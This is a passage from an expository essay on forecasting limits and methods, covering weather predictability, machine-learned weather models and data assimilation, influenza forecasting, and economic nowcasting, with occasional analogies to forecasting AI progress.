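All of this assumes a perfect model, and two meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, objected in a published comment. Zhang's ensembles left out some of the disturbances that ECMWF adds to its operational forecasts, including those that account for model error. Žagar and Szunyogh also noted that reducing every starting error to a tenth of its size removes the most error in the tropics and at large scales, where errors are largest, and they suspected that much of the gain came from there.

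In *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared their runs with ECMWF's archived operational ensemble for the same June dates, which includes the disturbances missing from their runs. The ensemble's forecasts separated faster than theirs for the first two days and at about the same rate afterwards, which answers the first objection well. They called the point about the tropics speculative and cited earlier experiments in which tiny errors grew similarly whatever scale they began at. But they had no computing time to rerun the forecasts, so the reply contains no new experiment that separates the tropics from everywhere else.

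Some independent evidence supports the idea that large-scale errors matter most. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggested that these errors may often limit regional forecasts, rather than only errors that grow from the smallest scales. If so, better observations could still improve forecasts a lot, because instruments can measure large-scale patterns far more easily than eddies inside clouds.

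The two sides also fitted mathematically equivalent equations but interpreted them differently. Žagar and Szunyogh used real forecasts, in which model error contributes to b. In Zhang's runs, b contains no model error because every forecast uses the same model. A curve of error against time is consistent with either interpretation, so the curve alone isn't enough to determine how much of the early error growth a better model would remove.

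Sun and colleagues conceded that, in practice, reducing the starting error alone "will surely not achieve" the five days, and that weather centres would also need a nearly perfect model. They acknowledged that the estimate could change once global models have grids finer than about 1 km and fully represent the rising air in storms.

### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026) challenge the two-week figure more radically in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They trace it to a 1966 study, older than Lorenz's argument, in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. They tested the two-week figure with GraphCast, a weather model trained on past records.

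The researchers tested 732 start times, two a day throughout 2020. For each one, they ran a forecast from the starting state in ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, compared it with ERA5 for the following days, and computed how a small change in each starting value would affect the error. They then adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and repeated the process up to 100 times for each forecast length, extending the forecast in stages from 2 days to 14. The procedure resembles 4D-Var with a window of weeks instead of 12 hours. Forecasters could not use it in real time because it requires data on the weather they are trying to predict.

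The adjusted starting conditions reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%, so the typical error fell by about 63%. The squared error fell by at least 77% on each of the 732 dates. Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days for 61 of the dates. Those forecasts stayed at least 60% correlated with the real pressure pattern for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

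They argue that this goes beyond a twin experiment because the forecasts followed the real atmosphere rather than another run of the same model. They think the most natural explanation is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least this long, and that small-scale errors affect them only weakly.

The experiment proves that GraphCast can stay close to the real weather for about a month from some starting states, but not that these states are closer to the truth than ERA5's. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of nearly identical states, the differences doubled about once a day after the first few days. At that rate, a small adjustment grows about a thousandfold in ten days and a millionfold in twenty. The procedure can therefore use small adjustments to push the forecast towards the known outcome, whether or not they correct real errors in the starting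 state.

The numerical precision they needed supports the same conclusion. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, they stopped at 14 days because longer forecasts required ever finer adjustments. They switched to 64-bit numbers for the 32-day forecasts. No instrument measures air temperature even to seven digits.

Some of the adjustments look physically sensible. On average they strengthened the tropical circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and other researchers have found from weather balloons that ERA5 makes part of it too weak. The average adjustment is the only part of the correction that a forecaster could plausibly apply without knowing the future, and adding it to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%. The rest of the correction was mostly specific to each date.

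Vonich and Hakim also gave the adjusted states to a second learned model, Pangu-Weather. If the adjustments had only corrected the state of the atmosphere, they should have helped both models about equally. But Pangu-Weather's squared error fell by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's had fallen by 62%, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. The comparison is a little unfair to the adjusted states because Pangu-Weather received only half of the correction. It starts from one moment, whereas GraphCast starts from two, six hours apart. Still, Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments partly improve the starting state and partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults.

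### Do learned models have a butterfly effect?

A 2023 test that Palmer describes gives another reason to be careful about using GraphCast to measure how far ahead weather can be predicted. Selz and Craig divided the starting errors by 1,000. The tiny errors then grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument requires, but not in Pangu-Weather, which is a machine-learned model like GraphCast.

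Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data. Weather records leave out small, fast motions, so a model can learn their average effect on large-scale weather without learning how errors in them grow. To test this, they trained 12 neural networks of the same design on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, made good forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. The network trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of error, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

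They found the same trade-off in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time shows rapid growth of small errors, much as a physics-based model does, but is useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may occur because the one-hour version runs 24 times as many steps, and each adds some error. It also generates more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues regard as a warning sign. The artificial system therefore gives clearer evidence of the trade-off.

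They also found that learned models can run backwards. A network trained to reconstruct earlier weather from later weather was useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forward network. Running the real equations backwards should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information and small errors grow very rapidly. The networks can do it evidently because they have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

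Newer learned models produce whole ensembles. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four, uncertainty passed from small scales to large ones, as it should, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models poorly reproduce its rapid early growth at small scales. Their evidence for this is thin because they used a single start date, and at scales of about 400 km three of the models had as much spread as ECMWF's ensemble from the first step, which left no room for growth. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started with much less spread, and that spread did not grow.

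So GraphCast may be able to follow the weather for a month partly because it lacks the process that sets Lorenz's limit. Vonich and Hakim can answer that the real atmosphere has that process, and the forecasts still followed the real atmosphere. The strength of this answer depends on whether the adjusted starting states contain real information about the atmosphere or only hindsight.

### Separating a bad start from a bad model

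Vonich and Hakim (2026) took up that problem in November in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. This time they also tried keeping the starting state fixed and adjusting GraphCast instead, making a separate small correction to its internal parameters for each of 36 start dates in 2017.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in squared error over ten days |
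|---|---|
| Starting state | 79% |
| Model | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model, with a new correction for each day | 87% |

Correcting the model reduces forecast error about as much as correcting the starting state. A correction to the model with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, equivalent to about 0.004% of GraphCast's parameters, reduced the error at ten days by 71%. A good fit to past weather is therefore weak evidence about whether the original error lay in the model or the starting state.

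The cooling room has the same ambiguity. A wrong value of a made the forecast for eight in the morning 5 degrees too low. Correcting a would fix the forecast, but so would wrongly assuming that the room was 34 degrees warmer than outdoors at ten in the evening, rather than 20. Similarly, AI forecasters could make a structural model match the latest results by raising either the assumed efficiency of current algorithms or the rate at which algorithms improve, and the two changes lead to different forecasts.

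In the room, a thermometer reading from ten o'clock would reveal the mistake. For the atmosphere, Vonich and Hakim tested each change to the starting state in Pangu-Weather as well as GraphCast. They kept a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's, they rejected it and adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead.

The measure was the typical error in the pressure pattern over ten days. Without the referee, the adjusted starting states reduced this error by 79% in GraphCast and 14% in Pangu-Weather. With it, the reductions were 31% and 21%, so most of GraphCast's original improvement came from changes that did not carry over to Pangu-Weather. When GraphCast also used the corrections to its parameters, its reduction rose to 75%. But those corrections made its day-five forecast 9% worse when it started from the original ERA5 state, so they do not improve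 the model in general.

Agreement between two models is better evidence than success in one, but both were trained on ERA5 and may share its errors. Vonich and Hakim write that their new results make it less certain that the 30-day forecasts were evidence of a longer limit, and that they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. The 21% improvement in Pangu-Weather is the more cautious estimate of the benefit of better starting states. If errors double every 1.5 to 3 days, that improvement amounts to roughly half a day to a day of extra lead time, and finding those states still required knowing the next ten days' weather.

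## Weather forecasts learned from past records

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather learned to forecast from decades of weather records, without equations for the motion of air or the flow of heat. By 2026, models of this kind were beating physics-based models on many measures. They are the strongest evidence that data can replace explicit equations. Meteorologists had tried to forecast from past records long before, with much less success.

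### Looking for a day like today

Analogue forecasting means finding a past day that resembles today and using what happened next as the forecast. Lorenz looked for such days in 1969, using the heights of three pressure levels at about 1,000 points over the northern hemisphere, twice a day for five years (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021, *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances*). Among the roughly 3,650 maps, he found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". Mediocre matches are of little use because the differences between the two days grow over time.

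Van den Dool calculated in 1994 that it would take about 10³⁰ years, or about 10²⁰ times the age of the universe, to observe two weather patterns that match over the whole northern hemisphere to within observational error. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), a post on a US government climate site, describes the calculation.

*The prediction of future from the past* (2012) explains why the number is so large. Suppose the weather has D independent variables, each varying over a range L, and a match has to be within ε of today's value on every one. A random past state matches on one variable with a probability of about ε/L, and on all of them with a probability of about (ε/L)ᴰ. The record therefore needs roughly

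M = (L/ε)ᴰ

past states, which grows exponentially with D. For matches to within a tenth of each variable's range, the formula gives:

| Independent variables | Past states needed | Years of record at two maps a day | Improvement in the closest match if the record grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 54% |
| 6 | 1 million | 1,400 | 32% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 14 million | 21% |
| 33 | 10³³ | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 7% |

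In this simplified picture, Van den Dool's estimate corresponds to about 33 independent variables. With that many variables, even ten times as much data barely improves the best match.

D counts only variables that move independently. The 2012 paper compares two versions of a simulated system, one with 20 variables and one with 21. Matching past states were easier to find for the 21-variable version, because its variables moved together so closely that it behaved as if it had about three. The 20-variable version behaved as if it had between six and seven, and ten million past states were too few to find a match within 1% of the largest distance between states.

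Past records work well for predicting tides. Laplace had worked out the equations, but they were impractical to solve for real coastlines. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin instead predicted the water level at a port by adding up 10 or 20 regular waves. They knew the waves' periods from the motions of the Moon and Sun, and fitted each wave's height and timing to the port's past water levels. Later studies found that tidal records behave as if they had only three or four variables.

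El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, has been harder to forecast this way. In September 2014 the climate post listed the six past years whose Pacific temperatures most resembled that year's. Three had led to an El Niño by winter and three had not. This range of outcomes was wider than the range from the best physical and statistical models, and forecasters had largely given up analogue systems over the previous two decades. *Formulation and Learning Of The Forecasting Problem* (Calvello, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) notes that analogue forecasts can also jump, because a tiny change in today's weather can make a different past day the closest match.

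### Learning a rule instead of finding a match

A learned weather model doesn't look for a matching day. It learns how the weather changes over a few hours and applies that rule repeatedly. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, give the general form, which for a six-hour step is

x(t + 6 h) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − 6 h))

Here x is the state of the atmosphere on a grid, and f is a neural network. Developers adjust the network's parameters until its predictions fit the training record. In the cooling room, f would be −0.1 × x(t), and a forecaster could estimate the 0.1 from thermometer readings without knowing anything about heat. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, each starting from the result of the previous one.

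Van den Dool's estimate of 10³⁰ years doesn't apply to the network, probably because the rule it learns is mostly local. Over six hours, the weather in one place depends mainly on conditions within several hundred kilometres, and the same physics applies everywhere. Forty years of six-hourly records contain only about 58,000 maps of the globe, far too few to find a match. But on a grid of a million points, those maps contain about 60 billion examples of local change. Many of these examples are nearly the same, since neighbouring points have similar weather, but the network still has far more than 58,000 cases to learn from.

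Google DeepMind trained GraphCast and GenCast on about four decades of ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. GraphCast produces a single forecast. Its training penalised squared error, which favours smooth forecasts because a sharp storm predicted in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the storm occurred and once where it was predicted. GenCast produces an ensemble of forecasts, which differ because each run starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a plausible next state.

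ECMWF's AIFS has a single version, which became operational in February 2025, and an ensemble version, AIFS ENS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that limiting the single version's outputs to physically possible values substantially improved its rain forecasts, so some explicit physical knowledge still helped.

A longer training record seems to matter little at this point. Developers normally train AIFS on ERA5 from 1979 onwards, but *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) had to start in 1993 because the ocean data went back no further. Losing those 14 years had a negligible effect on the forecasts. The developers then fine-tuned the model on 2016–2022 only, partly because observations from those years are denser and better.

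### How the learned models score

ECMWF put its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025, with 51 forecasts per run, and reported that it outperformed physics-based models on many measures by up to 20% (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the learned ensemble forecast temperature near the ground better than the physical ensemble, but wind speed 10 metres up less well. The second version of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026. ECMWF (2026) reported that the new version's single forecast beat the newly upgraded physical model on ocean waves and snow cover, which AIFS had not predicted before.

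Google's latest model is WeatherNext 3. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, trained it on data up to the end of 2023 and tested it mainly on 2024. Their score compares the whole ensemble with what happened, and lower is better. For the upper atmosphere, WeatherNext 3 improved on its predecessor by about 5%, equivalent to six hours of extra lead time, in little more than a year. At the historical rate of one day per decade, a six-hour gain would take two and a half years.

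WeatherNext 3 scores even better against ECMWF's physical ensemble. At short lead times, its temperature errors were up to 40% lower at weather stations that Google had kept out of the training data. This comparison gives WeatherNext 3 an advantage, because Google trained it on thousands of other stations and adjusted the physical forecasts only for altitude. Weather services usually correct raw forecasts for local conditions before issuing them.

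The measured improvement in rain forecasts depends heavily on the data used to check them. The error was up to 60% lower than that of the physical ensemble and Google's previous model when checked against a satellite-based rainfall estimate, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. Google also used the satellite estimate in training, so the radar and gauge figures are more trustworthy.

Rasp and colleagues also compared WeatherNext 3 with the second version of AIFS ENS from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better in the upper atmosphere over the first week of each forecast, though they warn that six weeks is a small sample.

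Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An improvement of that size usually takes about a decade. The US National Hurricane Center already uses the model, though not on its own. When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in 2025, the centre used it alongside physics-based models and measurements from aircraft and satellites, according to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center*.

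### The physical model behind the data

A weather centre makes a reanalysis by running one fixed physical model over decades of old observations and using them to correct the model's estimates as it runs. GraphCast was trained on a reanalysis called ERA5, which already contained estimates of the wind over empty stretches of ocean, so GraphCast did not have to infer them from scattered measurements.

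AIFS ENS also starts from the states that ECMWF prepares for its physical ensemble, reduced to a coarser grid (*Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, 2026). Beucler and colleagues conclude that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling". If physical models got worse, the learned models' training data and starting states would get worse too.

Because of this dependence, ECMWF's upgrade of its physical model in May 2026 also changed the states that WeatherNext 3 starts from. To include as much data from the new system as possible, Google trained the operational version on data up to 30 June and added test data that ECMWF had produced with the new system since January.

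A learned model can beat the physical model that produced its training data, partly because a reanalysis contains information from observations as well as from the model. The physical model's ten-day forecast drifts away from reality, while the reanalysis for the same ten days is corrected with real measurements every few hours. A network trained on the corrected states can learn to avoid some of the drift.

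Models learned from past records have replaced the physical equations for predicting the atmosphere's next complete state from its current one. They have had more trouble with the separate task of estimating the complete state from incomplete observations.

### Learned models inside an assimilation cycle

*Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that Bonavita cited, which gave learned models a demanding version of that task. Every six hours, an ensemble Kalman filter corrected 80 forecasts, inferring winds, temperatures and humidity from their correlations with surface pressure. Earlier work had shown that this method, used with a physical model, can estimate the weather as accurately as a modern three- to four-day forecast.

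The model runs started on 29 August 2021 and were meant to last two months. A US physical model remained stable, but three purely learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and SFNO, broke down within four weeks as small-scale noise built up.

The experiment also tested two versions of NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for large-scale air motion with learned components. One broke down within two weeks, while the other remained stable, with errors 20–40% larger than the physical model's. Both versions contain the equations, so the equations alone were not enough to keep the model stable. The stable version had a coarser grid, and its developers had trained it to produce realistic ensembles, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

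Slivinski and colleagues then filtered the noise out of GraphCast's corrections. This stopped the breakdown, but the errors 5 km up were two to three times as large as the physical model's, and about as large as those from assuming average weather. GraphCast still fitted the surface pressure measurements about as well as the physical model did, so someone who checked it only against the data it was receiving would have thought it was working.

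GraphCast failed because the links between its variables were wrong. Over successive cycles, the correlation between surface pressure and conditions higher up became too weak, so pressure readings carried less and less information about the rest of the atmosphere. In another test, the researchers assimilated a single pressure reading in the North Pacific. In the physical model, the correction sent out a ripple called a gravity wave. In GraphCast, the correction produced no such wave and extended too far upwards.

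Later experiments went better. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025) used a learned model called ClimaX and assimilated wind, temperature and humidity as well as surface pressure. Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) report in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* that the ClimaX assimilation cycle remained stable. They had the clearest success so far, using GraphCast itself.

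Toedtli and colleagues used a physical model to produce the best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, and used the spread and correlations of an ensemble of 20 GraphCast forecasts to weight the observations. Every six hours they shifted the ensemble so that its average matched the best estimate. They ran this system for a month of 2018 with real data from balloons, aircraft and satellites, and compared it with one that differed only in using the physical model for the ensemble as well.

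The version with GraphCast had slightly smaller errors at most heights. It did worse near the top of the model, partly because GraphCast's grid ends lower than the physical model's and the missing values had to be extrapolated. The physical model ran on a 120 km grid, much coarser than those operational centres use, so it is easier to beat than ECMWF's system.

The earlier result still stands, because GraphCast had a much easier task here, with far more observations and a physical model that kept it from drifting. Toedtli and colleagues acknowledge that this restricted role may explain part of the success, and they propose a next test in which GraphCast also produces the best estimate.

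### Learning from raw observations

Another approach is to learn directly from measurements instead of from a reanalysis. GraphDOP, from ECMWF, and Aardvark Weather learn to predict the weather from the readings of many kinds of instruments, without a separate assimilation step.

Calvello and colleagues show that learning forecasts from past records can work in principle. Past values of the visible variables can contain enough information to predict their future values, even if other variables are hidden. They prove this for systems that meet a mathematical condition and have no measurement noise. Real weather observations are noisy, and their coverage changes from hour to hour.

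In September 2026 Rasp and colleagues called the results of global systems of this kind promising, but noted that most were not operational or had coarser grids than physics-based models. Slivinski and colleagues report that FuXi Weather, which uses learned models for both assimilation and forecasting, beat ECMWF's main physical forecast on some variables, but its advantage began only between the third and seventh day of the forecast. Beucler and colleagues add that even these systems are not fully independent of physical models, because they learn from some observational products that were made with physical models.

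WeatherNext 3 starts from ECMWF's analysis but also takes in the latest hourly satellite images, so it can issue a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours. This gained two to three hours of lead time for rain, entirely because the hourly forecasts start from information that is on average about three hours more recent.

Google also trained WeatherNext 3 to predict readings at weather stations. Learning from observations alone left strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some polar seas. The team added 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values from ECMWF's reanalysis and forecasts. These physical-model estimates were the best available substitute where instruments were missing. Adding them greatly reduced the biases without lowering accuracy at real stations held out from training.

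### Record-breaking weather

An analogue forecast cannot predict record-breaking weather, because it copies weather that has already happened. A neural network can produce values outside its training data, but it has had no examples of them to learn from. Citing three studies, Beucler and colleagues conclude that learned models can do worse than physical ones on record-breaking extremes.

Adding years of training data only slowly reduces the chance of weather outside the range of that data. In a stable climate, the chance that next year would bring a new record high temperature at a given place would be 1 in 41 after 40 years of data and 1 in 81 after 80 years. A warming climate makes record highs more frequent than that. People who forecast AI progress almost always have to predict outside the range of their data, because the capability they want to predict is normally higher than any measured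 so far.

Some failures on extreme weather come from flaws in the training data, and these are easier to fix. Beucler and colleagues compared forecasts of Typhoon Saola in 2023. Pangu-Weather and GenCast predicted its path realistically for the first few days but predicted its strength poorly. ERA5, the dataset on which such models usually train, misrepresents the strength of tropical cyclones. A small statistical model recovered much of the missing accuracy by estimating the storm's strength from the surrounding weather in the forecast. Google's cyclone models now also train on records of observed storms.

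Evidence on forecasts of heavy rain is still missing. Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3's rain probabilities only up to 4 mm in six hours, because heavier falls were too rare in their data to give reliable scores.

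## Influenza and economic forecasts, where the equations are only approximate

Meteorologists know the equations that air obeys, although learned models can sometimes forecast without them. Nobody has equations as accurate for an influenza season or an economy, because both depend on what people decide to do. AI progress does too, so influenza and economic forecasting are a fairer test than weather forecasting of what data assimilation can do with a rough model.

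### Running out of people to infect

The standard epidemic model divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), those who are infected (I) and those who have recovered and are immune. Each day,

change in S = −βSI/N

change in I = βSI/N − I/D

D is the number of days a person stays infectious, and β measures how easily the virus spreads. Their product, R₀, is the number of people that one infected person would infect if everyone were susceptible. In the version most used for influenza, called SIRS, recovered people also slowly lose their immunity.

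At any moment, an infected person infects R₀ × S/N others on average. The outbreak grows while that number is above 1 and shrinks once too few susceptible people are left to keep it there. An exponential curve fitted to the early weeks would keep rising, so the prediction of a decline comes from the model rather than from the early data.

The early data also leave much of the model undetermined. *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (2026) estimates that each infected person in California infected about 1.2 others at the start of the 2024–25 season. That could mean an R₀ of 1.5 with 80% of people susceptible, or an R₀ of 2 with 60% susceptible. The two cases look almost the same at first, but if people stay infectious for three days, the first case peaks about four days later than the second, with 1.2% of the population infected instead of 0.9%. A survey of how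 many people were already immune would help tell the two cases apart, but more accurate case counts in October would hardly help.

### Correcting the model every week

In 2012 Jeffrey Shaman and Alicia Karspeck applied the weather method to this model. Columbia University's *This Week's Forecast* traces the idea to a conversation in which Karspeck recommended borrowing assimilation techniques from weather forecasting.

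Their system runs a few hundred copies of the SIRS model, each with its own random values for the numbers of susceptible and infected people, R₀ and the other parameters. Every week an ensemble Kalman filter moves the copies towards the latest estimate of new infections. It also uses the correlations across the copies to correct R₀ and the number of susceptible people, which nobody measures. Estimating the parameters along with the state matters because each season's virus is different.

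Shaman and Karspeck tested the system on New York City's 2003–2008 flu seasons after those seasons were over. The review *Application progress of ensemble forecast technology in influenza forecast* reports that the system could predict the timing of the peak about seven weeks ahead. Forecasts were more accurate when the copies' predictions were closer together.

The system first ran live in 2012–13, for 108 US cities. By the end of December, 63% of its forecasts predicted the peak to within a week, nearly twice the share for the best method based on reshuffling past seasons. Most cities peaked two to four weeks later, so the reliable lead time was much shorter than seven weeks.

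The system estimated infections partly from Google searches, and heavy news coverage that January probably made healthy people search for influenza too. The search-based estimates rose to about twice the official ones. In 17 cities, they implied more infections over the season than there were people in the model. The filter could not correct for this by adjusting the state or R₀, because the error was in the observation operator, the rule that converts searches into infections.

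Other teams found it just as hard to forecast the peak early. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held its first forecasting contest the next winter. *Results from the centers for disease control and prevention's predict the 2013–2014 Influenza Season Challenge* reports that only one of 13 forecasts made at the start of December predicted the timing of the peak to within a week. By 19 December, two of 13 did.

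### Structural against statistical models

*A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models over seven US seasons, from 2010–11 to 2016–17. The models forecast the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. Each model's score is roughly the average probability it gave to what happened, so higher is better. A baseline that always forecasts the historical average for the time of year scored 0.20 overall.

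This table compares the three best statistical models with the three best models built on equations like those above:

| What they forecast | Statistical | Structural |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 2 weeks ahead | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 weeks ahead | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 4 weeks ahead | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Start of the season | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Height of the peak | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Week of the peak | 0.34 | 0.32 |

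The structural models were ahead only at two weeks, by 0.01, and the statistical models' lead at three and four weeks was also too small to matter in practice. Columbia's SIRS model with an ensemble Kalman filter was the best single model for the week-ahead forecasts, although its one-week forecasts came from a statistical model that used Google searches. A weighted combination of statistical models had the best overall score.

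Two of the three statistical models in the table are related to analogue forecasting and look for similar stretches of past seasons. Finding a match for the weather of a whole hemisphere is hopeless, but an influenza curve for one region probably has few independent variables. But another analogue method came third from last, so the details of the method matter a lot.

Lead times are counted from the latest data, which were about two weeks old, so "four weeks ahead" means about two weeks into the future. Only seven of the 22 models beat the baseline four weeks ahead in at least six of the seven seasons, compared with 15 one week ahead. The timing of the peak was also hard to predict. One week before the peak, only three models gave at least a 30% chance to the correct week or one next to it, compared with 14 in the peak week itself.

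Reich and colleagues suggest that the structural models had no advantage because their equations don't cover who goes to the doctor, how doctors diagnose them or how clinics report cases, all of which also affect the percentage of visits for influenza-like illness. Several teams, including the one at Los Alamos whose model did best at forecasting the start and peak of the season, therefore add a statistical correction to the structural model.

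Better data would have helped both kinds of model. Clinics report late, and the CDC eventually revised 10% of the weekly figures by more than half a percentage point. When the first figure was 2.5 to 3.5 points too low, the scores of four of the best models fell by an average of 0.29, most of a good model's usual score. In one region in 2015–16, revisions moved the start of the season from the second week of January back to December and then forward to late January.

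Since 2021 the CDC's contest has used hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, a cleaner measure of the disease. If a poor measure had been the structural models' only problem, they should then have pulled ahead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts one to four weeks ahead by their error relative to a simple baseline, so 1 equals the baseline and lower is better. A statistical model from Carnegie Mellon came first in 2021–22 with 0.74, and the best structural model scored 0.83. In 2022–23 a structural model came first with 0.61, just ahead of Carnegie Mellon's 0.67, but another structural model came last with 1.88. These results are weak evidence that the cleaner measure helped structural models, because there were only two purely structural models in the first season and three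 in the second.

Results from Italy's 2023–24 season have a similar spread. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reports relative error scores of 0.73 and 1.64 for two structural models, with two statistical models between them at 0.85 and 1.09.

The choice of structural model seems to matter more than whether a forecast uses one at all. In Hong Kong, where influenza can spread in any season, *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics* tested several SIRS models with the same kind of filter. The best version, which included climate and more varied assumptions about immunity, made point forecasts that were 3% more accurate than a standard statistical model's and 24% more accurate than the plain SIRS model's, so the plain model did worse than the statistical one. The best version predicted the peak to within a week 78% of the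 time one week ahead and 57% of the time four weeks ahead, though these figures somewhat overstate its accuracy because it was picked as the best of several versions.

Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, found that a combination of statistical and structural models forecast the 2016–17 US season more accurately overall than the individual methods did.

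Neither approach forecasts sudden change well. The CDC contest publishes a combined forecast from all the teams, with a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Mathis and colleagues found that in one week of late November 2022, as admissions rose steeply, the range for one-week forecasts contained the outcome in only 29% of cases. In the worst week for four-week forecasts, the range contained the outcome in 15% of cases.

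Live contests also show how much a back-test can overstate a method's accuracy. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which completes a partly observed season much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. In the live contest of 2023–24, it came 24th of 27 on the main error score. An improved version that its developers later ran on the same season would have come fifth of 32. The improvement was at least partly real, because Influpaint came first of 36 on that score in the live contest of 2024–25, though only 11th on the relative version of the score.

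### Estimating the present state of an economy

Governments publish figures for a quarter's economic output weeks after the quarter ends. Nowcasting means estimating the current figure from indicators that come out sooner, such as factory production, retail sales and business surveys. A common method assumes that a few hidden factors, for instance the general strength of demand, move all the indicators together. With one factor F, indicator i is

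xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly the indicator responds to the factor and eᵢ is everything else that affects it. A second equation, fitted to past data, predicts this month's F from last month's. A Kalman filter starts from that prediction and corrects it as each indicator comes out. If an indicator is late, the filter makes no correction for it and carries on.

This is data assimilation without a theory of what causes growth. The equation that moves F forward is a form of trend extrapolation, and the only other structure is the assumption that the indicators share a few factors.

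### When extra series make a forecast worse

Using every available series in a method like this does not necessarily improve the forecasts. In *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?*, Boivin and Ng (2003) found that as few as 40 well-chosen series often forecast as well as 147, or better.

Extra readings from thermometers with identical faults were useless, but here extra series can make the estimate worse. Suppose ten indicators each measure F with an independent error of variance 1. Their average has an error variance of 0.10. Now add ten near-copies of an eleventh indicator, equally accurate, and average all 20. The error variance rises to 0.275, because half of the average now depends on a single error. Adding ten independent indicators instead, each with an error variance of 5, would raise it to 0.15.

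A forecaster who knew the variances and correlations of all the errors could avoid this by giving the ten copies together the weight of one indicator, which would reduce the variance to 0.09. But 147 series have 10,878 variances and covariances, and Boivin and Ng had at most 480 months of data to estimate them from. Principal components, the usual way of extracting the factors, ignores the correlations between errors. For 115 of the 147 series, the error had a correlation above 0.5 with that of some other series, and for two stock price indexes the correlation was 0.99. An index that combines many AI benchmarks could have the same problem if several of them test nearly the same skill.

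Boivin and Ng forecast eight US economic variables a year ahead for 1971 to 1997. The table gives the forecast error relative to the error of a forecast from each variable's own past, so lower is better. The first column of results averages production, income, sales and employment, and the second averages four measures of prices.

| Series used | Real economy | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| All 147, unweighted | 0.759 | 0.808 |
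| 33, chosen using the whole record | 0.723 | 0.811 |
| 33, chosen using only data available at the time | 0.752 | 0.851 |
| All 147, with less weight on those with correlated errors | 0.719 | 0.811 |

The 33 series forecast the real economy better than the full set, but mainly when Boivin and Ng chose them with hindsight. A forecaster choosing them at the time would have roughly matched the full set on the real economy and done worse on prices. The result is also fragile, since the error for the 33 series chosen with hindsight rose to 0.937 when Boivin and Ng estimated the correlations with three factors instead of six. Keeping all the series but giving less weight to those with correlated errors was safer. This beat the unweighted version on the real economy with either three or six factors, and with six it did better for about 65% of all 147 series.

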